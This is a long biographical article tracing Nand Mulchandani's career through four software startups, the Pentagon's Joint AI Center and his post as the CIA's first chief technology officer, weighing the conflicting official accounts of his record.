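# Nand Mulchandani: from Silicon Valley founder to chief technology officer of the CIA

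## Who is Nand Mulchandani, and which companies did he found or run?

Nand Mulchandani is an American software entrepreneur who spent more than two decades in Silicon Valley before he went to work for the US government. From June 2022 to June 2025 he was the CIA's first chief technology officer, responsible for the agency's choice and use of technology. Before that he helped to found or run four companies: Oblix, Determina, OpenDNS and ScaleXtreme. They mostly sold enterprise infrastructure software, which organisations use to run and protect their computer systems, and larger firms bought all four. Mulchandani co-founded three of the companies and was chief executive of two of those three, as well as of the fourth.

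| Dates | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| From 1991 | Sun Microsystems | Engineer, compilers and chip design |
| From 1996 | Oblix | Co-founder, exact title unknown |
| 2003–2007 | Determina (at first Araksha) | CEO from May 2003; a vice president by September 2005 |
| 2007–2008 | VMware | Senior director for security products |
| November 2008–late 2009 | OpenDNS | CEO |
| About 2010 | Accel Partners | Entrepreneur-in-residence |
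| 2010–2014 | ScaleXtreme | Co-founder and CEO |
| From 2014 | Citrix | Vice president, strategy and market development |
| 2019–2022 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Pentagon | CTO; acting director for four months in 2020 |
| June 2022–June 2025 | CIA | CTO |
| 2025–26 | Hoover Institution, Stanford | Visiting fellow |

### Mountain View, Delhi, Cornell and Sun

Mulchandani was born in Mountain View, California, in what was becoming Silicon Valley. His father, a mechanical and industrial engineer, had moved there in the late 1960s to work at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the Valley's first chip makers. On *The Langley Files*, the CIA's podcast, Mulchandani remembered running around the factory floor as a child. He still has his father's typewritten business plan for Opto Tech, a company that would build electronics to recognise printed characters.

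Mulchandani was not born in India, but he had much of his early schooling there after his family moved to Delhi when he was eight. His father's relatives all lived in India (his mother was a Dutch citizen), and his father wanted the children to know them and the culture. In *Nand Mulchandani* (2024), an interview published by Stanford's Graduate School of Business, he called the move a tough transition. The schools were more competitive than he was used to and focused heavily on science and mathematics. He also did a lot of debate and drama on the side.

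He graduated from Cornell University in 1991, during a recession, with a degree in computer science and mathematics. He then joined Sun Microsystems, which made workstations and servers, in Mountain View, where he worked on chip design and compiler optimisation. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, and optimising it makes those instructions run faster. The Hoover Institution, the policy research centre at Stanford where he became a visiting fellow in 2025, describes him as a compiler architect and credits him with a patent on dynamic code generation, in which a program produces new machine instructions as it runs. Hoover doesn't give the patent's number or date.

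### Four startups, and several accounts of them

The official accounts agree well enough about his youth but not about his startups. When the CIA (2022) announced his appointment on 29 April 2022, it said that he "co-founded and was CEO of" several successful startups and listed all four companies.

Hoover more carefully lists Mulchandani as co-founder and leader of ScaleXtreme, Determina and Oblix, and puts OpenDNS in a separate list of places where he held "senior leadership roles", with VMware, Citrix and Accel Partners. Stanford GSB says he co-founded three startups and managed another. On the CIA's podcast, Mulchandani described OpenDNS as a company "that I joined as a CEO".

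The CIA's press release is wrong about OpenDNS, and Mulchandani has said as much on the agency's own programme. Its other claim, that he was chief executive at every company, is harder to check because it depends on what happened at Oblix in the 1990s and how long he remained chief executive of Determina.

### Oblix

After Sun, Mulchandani tried several projects of his own, which failed. He decided he needed a professional degree and got into Harvard Business School. Then, at lunch in Mountain View with friends who had a startup, he ran into a group that included Sandeep Johri. Johri was thinking of starting a company for intranets, the private internal websites that businesses had just begun to build. Mulchandani deferred Harvard to join the venture. He deferred about three times in all and turned down the place in 2000.

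Oblix's first product was a package called the IntraPower Suite, and Sun, his old employer, was among the customers. The next product, Corporate Services Automation, kept a profile of every employee, which Oblix called a "digital persona", and used it to provide and track whatever that employee needed from the company. Oblix stored the profiles in a directory, a central list of people that other programs can consult through a common standard. An administrator who hires, moves or dismisses somebody can then update the directory once instead of correcting the record separately in each system.

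When the product was about to go on sale, Tech Monitor reported that it would cost about $35 a user. It also reported that Oblix had started with roughly $800,000 of seed money in June 1996, had raised $3.6 million in a second round, and was looking for another $10 million to $12 million. The company had grown from eight people to about 45 and expected revenue of $3 million to $3.5 million that year.

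Mulchandani was still explaining directories for Oblix in March 1999. His slides from that month, *Ready For A Directory Enabled World?* (1999), cover designing a directory and creating a digital persona. They include his Oblix email address but no job title.

The missing title matters because the company changed chief executives that same year, and Mulchandani was neither the old one nor the new one. Tech Monitor reported that Gordon Eubanks, who had run the software company Symantec for 15 years, had agreed to become CEO, and that Johri, then president and CEO, would stay as chairman. CRN's *Oblix Deal To Give Oracle Wide-Ranging ID Management* confirms that Eubanks was still CEO when the database company Oracle bought Oblix in March 2005. If Mulchandani was ever chief executive of Oblix, it must have been in the first three years, before Johri. That seems unlikely, since the startup was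 Johri's idea. But no source names the chief executive in 1996, and the CIA's sentence about all four companies is the only direct evidence that Mulchandani held the job.

By the time of the sale, Oblix had moved on to managing logins and access. Its software let employees sign in once to reach every application they were allowed to use (single sign-on). It also created user accounts and controlled what each could open. Waters (2005), in *Oracle Expands ID Management Offering with Oblix Acquisition*, put the staff at about 200 and listed Coca-Cola, General Motors, British Airways and the US Postal Service among the customers. Oracle's existing identity software worked mainly with its own products. Having just bought PeopleSoft, a maker of business applications, Oracle needed software that worked with a mixture of systems. It did not disclose the price it paid for Oblix. By then, Mulchandani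 had been at his next company for almost two years.

### Determina

That company launched in May 2003 as Araksha, which siliconindia translated as Sanskrit for "security". Its technology came from years of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by the computer scientist Saman Amarasinghe, who became CTO. At launch, the company obtained an exclusive licence from MIT and $3 million from the venture capital firms Mayfield and Bessemer, and Mulchandani became CEO.

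siliconindia's wording makes him sound like a hire, whereas he speaks of a company that he started. The two are compatible: a startup built on university research often has inventors and a businessman who arrives on the first day, and all of them count as founders. But the invention was not his.

The invention took a different approach from the security products that most companies were then buying. The worms of the early 2000s, such as Code Red and Blaster, spread by exploiting the way programs store data in memory. A program sets aside a stretch of memory, called a buffer, for data that arrives from outside. If the program does not check the length of that data, an attacker can send more than the buffer holds, and the surplus spills into the memory next to it. There it can overwrite the address that tells the processor which instruction to carry out next. The attacker includes his own instructions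 in the same data and makes the address point to them, so the processor runs them as though they belonged to the program.

Most defences relied on signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. A new worm got through until a vendor had written its signature and customers had installed it. Determina's software, sold in 2004 as SecureCore and built on what the company called a Memory Firewall, needed no prior knowledge of a worm to stop it. According to Tech Monitor, it identified the parts of memory from which an application is allowed to execute code, and prevented the application from executing code in other protected areas. In the attack above, the data still arrives and overflows, but the software stops the attack when the processor is about to run instructions from memory that should not contain any.

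Chip makers were building a similar protection, known as no-execute or NX, into their hardware, and Microsoft was about to support it in Windows XP, which raised doubts about whether customers needed SecureCore. Mulchandani replied that NX stopped only some of the attacks that SecureCore stopped, and that it would not help customers until they had bought new machines and developers had rewritten their applications. He had a commercial interest in making this case, and the second part of it was bound to weaken as companies replaced their computers.

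In April 2004, U.S. Venture Partners led a further $16 million round, which brought total funding to $19 million. The company, now called Determina, had 20 employees and a handful of customers, including Stanford University.

Determina's second product, LiveShield, came out in September 2005. It dealt with the flaws that the Memory Firewall could not cover, which Mulchandani estimated at about 30% of those on Windows servers. Such flaws are usually fixed with a patch from the software's maker, but businesses put off installing patches because this generally means restarting the machine. Determina (2005) quoted research by the consultancy Yankee Group that American companies took 63 days on average to install a patch. LiveShield extracted only the corrective code from Microsoft's patches and inserted it into the running system without a restart.

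Mulchandani was no longer in charge by the time of the same launch. Determina's press release names Matthew Powell as CEO, and CRN's *Startup Advises New Approach To Security* quotes Mulchandani as vice president of marketing and business development, who was signing up resellers. He was still CEO when SecureCore launched in 2004, so the change came within about a year of that release. Neither account gives a reason. CRN still put the company's funding at $19 million, and it is unknown whether the company raised more later.

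VMware bought Determina in August 2007. VMware makes software that lets one physical computer behave like several separate ones, and it wanted to use the Memory Firewall to make those virtual computers safer. Computer Weekly's *VMware acquires HIPS provider Determina* dated the deal to about 6 August and reported no price or formal announcement, because VMware was going public that month and had to keep quiet. An analyst at the research firm Gartner expected VMware to build the technology into its own software and stop selling Determina's products separately.

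The best estimate of the price is $15 million, from *Confab-ulous M&A at two cloud companies* by Daly, an analyst at the 451 Group. If that is right, VMware paid less than investors had put in. The CIA's "successful startups" is a generous description of such a sale, although VMware did take on the technology and made Mulchandani its senior director for security products, in charge of its security strategy.

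### OpenDNS

He stayed at VMware for a little over a year. Computerwoche reported that he took over as chief executive of OpenDNS on 5 November 2008, replacing its founder, David Ulevitch, who became CTO. VMware had ousted its chief executive, Diane Greene, that July, and other senior people had left since. Mulchandani denied that his departure was connected to theirs and called the new job "too good to pass by".

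OpenDNS was already operating, having launched its service in July 2006. When someone types amazon.com, a domain name system (DNS) server returns the numerical address the computer needs to connect. Internet providers normally run these servers for their customers, but OpenDNS let anyone use its servers for free. It promised faster answers, and it could block dangerous or unsuitable sites by refusing to return their addresses. The company funded the service through search advertisements.

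Mulchandani said he planned to keep building the consumer service and also bring OpenDNS to businesses, at first in branch offices or as a backup. On 21 October 2009 the company launched two paid services for organisations. Three weeks later OpenDNS (2009) announced that the services had more than 1,500 customers and quoted Mulchandani, as CEO, on the money those customers were saving. The company was then handling more than 19 billion lookups a day, up from 8 or 9 billion when he arrived.

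Ulevitch had his job back within weeks. According to *David Ulevitch* (Casado, 2018), written when Ulevitch joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the company's original investor had asked him to step aside and later needed cash. Ulevitch found new investors to buy out the original one and returned as CEO.

In a podcast conversation published as Ulevitch and Chokshi's *From Technical to Product to Sales CEO* (2019), Ulevitch says more bluntly that the investor fired him. His account is unreliable on dates. He remembered an 11-month gap that covered most of 2008, but Mulchandani held the job from 5 November 2008 until at least 11 November 2009, according to Computerwoche's report and the company's press release.

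The confusion over dates affects who gets credit for the company's move from advertising to paying business customers. Ulevitch said the company made this move at the end of 2009, after an oil and gas company asked for a support contract and immediately signed a $100,000 quote. But in his first month, Mulchandani had talked publicly about selling to businesses, and the paid services appeared while he was CEO, so the change began before Ulevitch's return. It is harder to judge how far Mulchandani drove it, because Ulevitch was CTO the whole time.

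Ulevitch said that during that year the company had unclear priorities and did not dismiss weak performers. He blamed the CEO at the time, until he realised that he had done no better himself.

Cisco, the network equipment maker, bought OpenDNS for $635 million in 2015. This is the only one of the four sales with a disclosed price. Mulchandani did not found OpenDNS, and he had left more than five years before the sale.

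### ScaleXtreme

After OpenDNS, Mulchandani joined the venture capital firm Accel Partners as entrepreneur-in-residence. Venture firms give that title to founders who are between companies, usually in the hope of investing in their next one, so Hoover overstates the position by listing Accel among his senior leadership roles. According to VentureBeat (2011), he laid the groundwork for ScaleXtreme while at Accel, and Accel put $2.5 million into its first round in 2010.

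This is the company that clearly fits the CIA's description. FinSMEs (2011) named Mulchandani as its co-founder and CEO, and Balaji Srinivasa as its co-founder and CTO.

ScaleXtreme's product was for system administrators, the people who keep an organisation's servers configured, updated and running. By 2011 those servers were often a mix of physical machines on the premises, virtual machines running on VMware's software, and servers rented by the hour from Amazon. ScaleXtreme let an administrator manage all of them from one online service. It also had a public library of scripts, short programs for routine jobs, which users could import and run on any managed server. The product took minutes to install, while older tools of this kind were expensive and slow to set up. The company planned to manage a customer's first two servers free and charge for the rest.

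In June 2011, ScaleXtreme raised $11 million in a second round led by Ignition Partners, with Accel also investing. *ScaleXtreme raises $11M from Ignition and Accel* (Merino, 2011) put the total at $13 million.

Citrix, whose software lets employees reach their work applications from any device, bought ScaleXtreme in May 2014 and mentioned the deal at the end of a blog post about something else. Xconomy's *Citrix Systems Acquires ScaleXtreme for Undisclosed Sum* (2014) does not include a price. The closest figure is the $65 million total that 451 Research's *Citrix stays tactical* gives for Citrix's four acquisitions in 2014, and ScaleXtreme's share of it is unclear. Citrix seems to have wanted the technology more than the business. VentureBeat reported that ScaleXtreme had closed registration to new customers and would stop providing its current service, and that Citrix planned to use what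 it had bought in its own product, Workspace Services.

Mulchandani went with it and became Citrix's vice president for strategy and market development. He later said that by then he had had enough of startups, and that his one career regret was never taking a company public. He next went to graduate school, at Stanford and then Harvard, to prepare for a run for Congress.

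## How did he reach the Pentagon, and what did he do at its AI center?

Mulchandani began preparing for Congress with a one-year master's in management at Stanford, which he finished in 2018. He told Stanford GSB about a class on the evolution of finance with Myron Scholes, who won a Nobel prize for his work on pricing options, and another on personal branding with the television presenter Tyra Banks. He also took classes on Congress and policymaking. The faculty told him he had no connections in Washington and pointed him to a mid-career programme at the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government.

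He went there for a master's in public administration and took classes on national security. His professors included the former defense secretary Ash Carter and the diplomat Nicholas Burns, who later became ambassador to China. Then the seat he was counting on did not open up. He does not name the seat or a party in the two interviews where he tells the story.

He was out of work when a Harvard classmate from the Navy introduced him to Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan of the Air Force. Shanahan was setting up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and wanted a technologist to work with him. Mulchandani said on the CIA's podcast that it took them 30 minutes to agree. He had no security clearance and had never been inside the Pentagon. He joined JAIC in 2019 as chief technology officer.

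### The JAIC and its operating model

The deputy secretary of defense ordered the creation of the Joint AI Center (JAIC) in June 2018, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020). Two months later, Congress passed a law requiring the department to name a senior official to coordinate its AI work. Mulchandani gave a different account in *Q&A with Joint AI Center Chief Technology Officer* (Tadjdeh, 2020), saying that Congress had "effectively created the JAIC" and left Shanahan to work out what it should do.

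The JAIC's duties soon grew. It was to build AI tools for the armed services and for the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. It was also to train a workforce, write the rules and ethics policy, and give the whole department a shared place to develop AI. Its first 27 posts went to people on loan for up to six months, so the staff kept changing.

Mulchandani later told Army Sustainment's *Sustainment Transformation* that when he arrived, about 150 people thought they reported directly to Shanahan. He and Shanahan split them into divisions with separate jobs. He also objected to the JAIC's practice of building single products for single customers. Speaking to a class described by Blank (2020) in *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*, he compared this to "using a peashooter against a tank." An office that small could change a department of some three million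 people only by building things that many units could use.

He borrowed half of his approach from venture capital, as he explained in February 2020 in Defense One's *The Pentagon's AI Shop Takes A Venture Capital Approach to Funding Tech*. When part of the military asked for help, the JAIC would send a mission team to find out which of the customer's data was relevant to the problem. A product manager would then decide what the software had to do. The Pentagon had program managers to administer programs, but no one in charge of the product itself.

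Next, a software company would get about half a million dollars to clean up a sample of the data and test whether an algorithm worked on it. The project would scale up to all the data only if that test succeeded. The customer also had to plan how the product would continue outside the JAIC, for instance as a "program of record" with its own place in the military budget. Mulchandani contrasted this with the Pentagon's habit of putting "a couple million bucks" on an idea and seeing what happened. He did not think Silicon Valley was much wiser, since many of its startups also fail and nobody hears about them.

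The other half came from companies that sell software to businesses. Colonels and Navy captains ran the mission teams, and Mulchandani told them to look for needs that several customers shared, as a sales force would. The JAIC finished reorganising this way in March 2020. By October, Mulchandani counted 32 products in six areas.

Shanahan thought highly of the result and called Mulchandani his most important hire at the JAIC. He may not be impartial, since the two are close friends and the reorganisation was partly Shanahan's own work.

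### Project Salus

The clearest example of the model in practice is Project Salus, which the JAIC built early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Its customers were the National Guard and Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending North America. They needed to know where food and other supplies were likely to run short.

The JAIC asked for the basic requirements and showed the officers a first version after seven or eight days, instead of spending a year on a specification. The officers were puzzled by something so "half-baked", Mulchandani said in VentureBeat's *The Pentagon's Joint AI Center wants to be like Silicon Valley* (2020). He had to explain that a week's work normally looks like that, and that his team would keep working closely with them to improve it. The product manager, lawyers, testers and mission team worked on it together. After two months they had a working prototype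 that used 40 models to make predictions about supply chains.

The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* reported in September 2020 that Northern Command was using JAIC products to predict supply problems. So the prototype seems to have reached its customer, which many such projects fail to do. The quality of the forecasts is unknown. Salus is also weak evidence for the venture capital part of the model, because no public account describes it having to pass a half-million-dollar trial. A pandemic also removes many obstacles that an ordinary project would face.

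A project on helicopter engines took longer, but its result is better documented. The JAIC worked with the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment on algorithms to predict when engines would fail. At first, staff had to collect the data from hard drives. Mulchandani said that on the maintenance projects generally, most of the early effort went into cleaning data, including mechanics' handwritten notes, and that writing the prediction algorithm was easier. By October 2020 the engine model was in service. Commanders could withdraw a helicopter when the model predicted a failure, and some of those engines did have a part that was about to fail. Mulchandani did not say how often the model raised false alarms.

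The last piece of his plan, the Joint Common Foundation, would let units build such things without the JAIC. It was to be an online workspace where anyone in the department could find data, computing power and AI tools. Mulchandani imagined a team at a remote base opening a secure laptop and writing 30 lines of Python code. The team would draw on ready-made services for maps, logistics or targeting, use its program for a month and then throw it away.

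Deloitte, a consulting firm, won a $106 million contract to build the Foundation. Janes (2020) reported that internal customers had early versions by 10 September, while the platform was still a prototype. A year later Mulchandani said that all the services were developing on it, which is a sign of adoption but not a measure of how much they built.

### Acting director

According to Defense Daily, Mulchandani took over from Shanahan on 1 June 2020 to run the JAIC until the Senate confirmed another three-star general. He returned to his old post on 1 October, after the Senate had confirmed Lt. Gen. Michael Groen of the Marine Corps.

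At his first press conference, on 8 July, the main news was a shift towards joint warfighting tools, which help commanders of several services act together. He said the JAIC was spending more on joint warfighting in the 2020 fiscal year than on all its other mission initiatives combined. MeriTalk's *JAIC Missions Expand to Cyber, InfoOps, Acting Director Says* lists the other five: health, business processes, threat reduction, logistics, and information warfare, which included cyber operations.

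Much of the new work was for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across all the services. An Army artillery unit, for example, would see what an Air Force drone sees almost at once. Mulchandani called JADC2 a collection of platforms that someone had to stitch together. The JAIC was building the AI that would run on top of them.

The shift had begun before he took charge. Defense Daily's *JAIC Director Places Battlefield AI As Top Priority, Discusses Need For Acquisition* reported that Shanahan had made battlefield tools the top priority for the coming year. The largest contract was also awarded under Shanahan. It was a five-year order worth up to $800 million for Booz Allen Hamilton, another consulting firm, to support the warfighting work. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains 'Overwhelming Support' From Tech Firms* (2020) dates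 the award to June, but VentureBeat reported it on 23 May.

The $800 million is a ceiling. Mulchandani acknowledged that it exceeded the JAIC's budget for the next few years and that the center would not spend it all, according to SD Québec's *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint war-fighting operations* (2020). He also said he was not relying on Booz Allen to build all the AI. The company's job was to bring in the best technology from elsewhere and make it run on drones and other equipment in the field.

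His second briefing, on 10 September, was more of a progress report. He said the department's AI specialists had gone from being "AI pioneers to being AI practitioners". He mentioned the engine model and a product that was helping to fight wildfires in California. He also announced a forum on military AI for allies and partners. According to the JAIC, 13 nations took part when it met on 15 and 16 September, and they mainly discussed ethical principles and how to apply them.

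### Weapons, ethics and China

At the July briefing, reporters asked about weapons. Shortly before retiring, Shanahan had said that the military was about to test its first "lethal" AI in the field. Mulchandani answered that many JAIC products would go into weapons systems, but that "none of them right now are going to be autonomous weapons systems" and a human operator would stay in control.

His example was the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant, which the JAIC was developing with the Army and the Marine Corps. An officer coordinating artillery and air support may have to follow 10 to 15 chat windows at once. The software would put the messages into a standard form and show the most important first, and the officer would still decide how to respond. Mulchandani's distinction is fair because the software does not fire weapons. But it could still help a commander choose what to strike, which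 was part of what Google's employees had objected to in 2018. Their protests against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, led Google not to renew its contract.

With the words "right now", Mulchandani's July answer described the JAIC's projects at the time and was no promise about later ones. Pentagon policy did not ban autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 required an elaborate review for any automated system that might kill people. In October, Mulchandani told Tadjdeh that the JAIC would begin with decision support and "work our way towards things like autonomy". One of its two main areas of new investment was AI for the manoeuvres of small units, though that could mean a robot that scouts ahead of soldiers without shooting at anyone.

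He could point to some concrete steps on ethics. In February 2020 the Pentagon had adopted AI principles that cover, among other things, human judgment over the use of AI, unintended bias, and testing throughout a system's life. The JAIC was writing these principles into its contracts, including Booz Allen's, and had its own testers and an ethics team led by a professional ethicist. According to Breaking Defense, the principles were not yet legally binding.

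In the same briefing, Mulchandani argued that relations with technology companies were good and said the JAIC had contracts with all the major ones, including Google. That was a real change since 2018, though health was the only field he mentioned when he discussed Google's work with Tadjdeh. He told Nextgov (*JADC2 tops Pentagon's artificial intelligence efforts*, 2020) and other reporters that companies were free to choose their projects, up to and including combat systems.

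He was more careful about China than many officials were. He conceded that its military and police had the world's most advanced systems for some purposes, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance and text analysis for censorship. He said the United States did not invest in such systems, but he believed it was ahead in the uses he thought mattered to national security, and he cited the JAIC's work as evidence. The comparison is weak because he gave no measure of what either country could do, and he was running the organisation he cited.

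### What outsiders found, and the merger

Outside reviewers had found the JAIC weaker than he made it sound. The center's own director commissioned the first review in December 2018, asking the research organisation RAND to assess the whole Defense Department's readiness for AI (Tarraf, 2019, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*).

RAND's researchers thought the Pentagon was right to have a central office. But in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, they wrote that the Pentagon had not given the JAIC the "visibility, authorities, and resource commitments" it needed, which made success "exceedingly difficult". The JAIC could only offer guidance to the Army, Navy and Air Force and could not control what they spent on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019). As one remedy, RAND suggested that Congress give the JAIC power over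 budgets and staff in the services. It also offered a weaker version that needed no new law.

*The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021) recommended that the JAIC write a five-year plan with measurable targets, and that the department regularly review all its AI investments. Mulchandani measured success by whether customers adopted the products. That is a sensible test for a software company, but the Pentagon could not have used it to judge whether the services were spending their much larger budgets well.

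The inspector general's audit came out on 29 June 2020, four weeks after Mulchandani became acting director. It covered the JAIC's other job, making rules, up to March of that year. Congress had wanted a standard definition of AI by August 2019, but there still wasn't one. The auditors found a missile project at the Air Force Research Laboratory that a technical manager counted as AI and the project's own manager did not. Without a definition, nobody could produce a reliable list of the Pentagon's AI projects. The JAIC had also missed a March 2020 deadline for a governance framework to set standards and priorities for the whole department.

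JAIC officials replied that they had lacked the authority to coordinate anybody until October 2019, when the Pentagon formally made their director its senior official for AI. Before then, they had concentrated on hiring, projects and the ethics principles. This is a reasonable defence for the first year, and it fits what RAND found. It is less convincing for the definition, because that required agreement more than authority.

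The department's chief information officer responded to the recommendations on the JAIC's behalf. He agreed to keep a central list of AI projects and review it twice a year, but the auditors found his answers unclear on the definition and on guidance for classifying AI secrets. RAND had doubted that a definition would help much because the technology changes quickly. The auditors disagreed, and their missile example is a good argument for at least a rough definition.

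In September, Mulchandani told reporters that the JAIC was making "great progress in AI governance". He may have been right about the months since March. But in March 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar gaps. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Pentagon had still not issued guidance that clearly defined who was responsible for what in AI, and its nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources needed.

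By then the JAIC was being merged into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), along with the Pentagon's chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers recruited from industry. This put data, software and AI under one leader, which made sense given how much of the JAIC's work had been cleaning data. But the delays continued, and the DoD Office of Inspector General later found the CDAO overdue with both its AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy.

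Mulchandani had expected the JAIC to disappear for a different reason. He liked to quote Shanahan's remark that there is no Department of Electricity, meaning that once AI was cheap and in everything, the Pentagon would no longer need a separate office for it. So far the Pentagon has kept one. In November 2026 it renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

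### "Software-Defined Warfare"

Mulchandani left the JAIC, saying he might return to government, and the CIA announced his next job in April 2022. That year he and Shanahan, by then retired, published "Software-Defined Warfare" with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They also argued the paper's case in an op-ed, which DefenseScoop's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)* page describes as arguing that the US military needs a new design and architecture based on technology.

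Mulchandani had already used the phrase in October 2020 in his talk to Blank's class, where he laid out the idea in two parts. The first was about software. The Pentagon's applications, he said, were "vertically integrated snowflake applications". Each had its own data, screen and way of doing everything, so the next one cost as much to build as the last. Internet companies build common services once and let every application use them, which makes each new application small and cheap. Without such a platform, he said, planning an operation across several military services took PowerPoint, Excel, whiteboards and a crowd of lieutenants, majors and colonels.

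The second part applied the same thinking to weapons. For decades, each generation of a weapon had been a bigger version of the one before, and Mulchandani thought this mostly produced bigger targets. His example was an aircraft carrier facing a hypersonic missile. Data centers once depended on large individual machines too, and the failure of one was a disaster. Engineers replaced them with many interchangeable machines, none of which held anything irreplaceable, so others could take over when one failed. He wanted combat systems that were likewise numerous, cheap enough to lose, and able to keep working when the enemy disrupts communications.

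The case for common software is stronger, because the Pentagon was plainly paying for the same things repeatedly. The comparison with data centers is harder to accept, because engineers there can count on a fast network between machines, whereas an enemy will try to cut the links between a military's drones, ships and headquarters. Mulchandani's team at a remote base needs those links to reach the shared maps and targeting services, and would need them most during an attack. Some of the services would have to run on equipment at the base, which would bring back some of the cost and complexity the platform was meant to remove.

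Another obstacle he identified was that nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for running shared application services. The JAIC could not do it because it was not set up to operate software day to day.

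## What did he do as the CIA's first chief technology officer, and what has he done since?

Unlike the Pentagon, the CIA already had an organisation for running shared technology. Since 2015 its Directorate of Digital Innovation had brought together the agency's computer systems, data, AI and cyber operations. William Burns, who became director in early 2021, was more worried about what American companies and China were developing outside the agency.

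### Why Burns created the post

That spring Burns began reviews of how the CIA dealt with China, technology, people and partnerships. He also had Dawn Meyerriecks, who led the science and technology directorate from 2014 to 2021, look at the agency's technology efforts. She told the New York Times, in a report that The Star reprinted as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), that the CIA had long believed it could do everything itself. She saw no reason it could not "adopt and adapt commercial technology".

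The CIA (2021) announced the resulting changes on 7 October 2021. It set up a China Mission Center and a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, which covered subjects including emerging technologies, economic security, climate change and global health. A mission center gathers people from across the agency to work on one country or problem. Burns also created the post of chief technology officer and a programme to bring in outside experts for a year or two. In March 2022 he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that nothing would matter more to the CIA's future than its ability to compete technologically, and he called technology "the main arena" of competition with China.

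Mulchandani says the CIA's call was unexpected. He had never visited the agency before he went to meet Burns. Afterwards he walked back to his car, where he had left his phone, and waited for a call. About ten minutes after the meeting, Burns called and offered him a job. Burns told him to take his time, and Mulchandani asked where to sign. The CIA announced the appointment on 29 April 2022, and he took the oath on 21 June.

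Mulchandani told Stanford GSB that the agency wanted a "dual-citizen" of Silicon Valley and the government, which helps explain why Burns chose him. After three years at the Pentagon, Mulchandani was one of the few people who qualified.

### The job and the directorate

The announcement described the job only loosely, as making sure the CIA used the newest technology and looking out for what was coming next. The Record's *CIA announces first-ever chief technology officer* reported that he would answer directly to Burns and lead the agency's technology strategy.

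Mulchandani later said that he helped to manage technology ranging from "shoe phones to internet-scale software". He also brought in commercial products, which the CIA then had to harden against adversaries who try to hack the agency every day. And he had to master six to ten emerging fields, such as semiconductors, biotechnology and fusion. The CIA needs that knowledge both for its own equipment and to advise the White House, Congress and other departments on where technology is going.

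However, others ran much of the agency's technology. According to the CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024), more than two years into his tenure the Directorate of Digital Innovation ran computer systems, AI and cyber operations, and had one office for working with private innovators and another for managing acquisitions. Its "Digital C-Suite" included the chief information officer, chief data officer and chief information security officer. The list doesn't include the chief technology officer, which fits with his reporting to Burns rather than to the directorate.

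So Mulchandani was one of the agency's leaders, but the people who ran the systems and dealt with contractors mostly worked for the head of the directorate, first Jennifer Ewbank and later Juliane Gallina. On the podcast he described his office as "an all Agency technology play" that brought together people from different directorates. That kind of job depends heavily on persuasion, and it is hard to tell how much he personally contributed to any result. The size of his staff and budget is not public.

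### Small operations and large systems

His first large task was to develop a technology strategy for the whole agency, which took most of his first year. The CIA presented the strategy as complete when it released his podcast interview on 9 March 2023. The strategy is not public, so the interview is the best guide to his aims.

He thought the CIA and the software industry worked in nearly opposite ways. A traditional spying operation stays secret by being small. Few people know about it, and its technology may serve one purpose in one place. A software company wants as many users as it can find. "The operations of a company," he said, are about "scale, scale, scale, scale, scale". Nearly all modern technology comes from such companies, so an agency that insists on small, special tools runs into the costs he had complained about at the Pentagon.

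The Pentagon gained little from its one-off products, but at the CIA, limiting how many officers use a device protects them. If an adversary discovers a device that one officer uses, it exposes one operation, but if a thousand officers use the same device, the adversary may be able to find them all. Mulchandani called combining the two approaches a huge challenge and didn't explain how he would do it. One sensible answer is to keep the tools used abroad varied and to look for scale at headquarters, in software for reading, translating and analysing. Nearly all the examples of AI he discussed in public were software of this kind.

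The question was urgent because of ubiquitous technical surveillance, the CIA's term for the cameras, biometric checks, phones and other devices that can keep an officer under almost constant watch. Mulchandani called the mobile phone "the single most amazing yet evil device" his colleagues had to deal with, and spoke of the "digital dust" that everyone throws off.

An officer travelling under a false name could once get past a border guard with a good passport and a good story. Now a fingerprint or face scan at the border may match one taken years earlier under a different name. Cameras in the city can record his route to a meeting, and phone data can show who else was there. Leaving his phone at the hotel may not help much, since a phone that never moves also looks odd. Even if nobody suspects him at the time, his source may come under suspicion a year later, and investigators can then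 search the records for people the source met.

Keeping an operation small does little against this, because the other side collects data on everyone and doesn't need to choose whom to follow. The CIA therefore needs large systems of its own, at least to work out what traces its officers leave. Mulchandani said technology was forcing the agency to change its "business model", and that he also wanted to "turn the tables" by using the same advances to the agency's advantage.

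Some evidence suggests that the agency made progress. Burns told the New York Times in January 2025 that new CIA technologies were helping spies move around cities where authoritarian governments run AI-powered cameras. He didn't say how the technologies worked or who was responsible for them, and he said the agency had to go "faster and further".

### Buying from companies

According to The New York Times, Mulchandani's mandate was to make it easier for private companies to sell new technology to the CIA. Companies can't easily find out what to offer, because the agency's needs are secret, and then they have to get through its bureaucracy. Mulchandani unrolled a six-foot chart for the reporter, showing the approvals and other steps that lead to a contract. Each rule had a reason, often an earlier contract that went wrong, but together the rules kept companies away.

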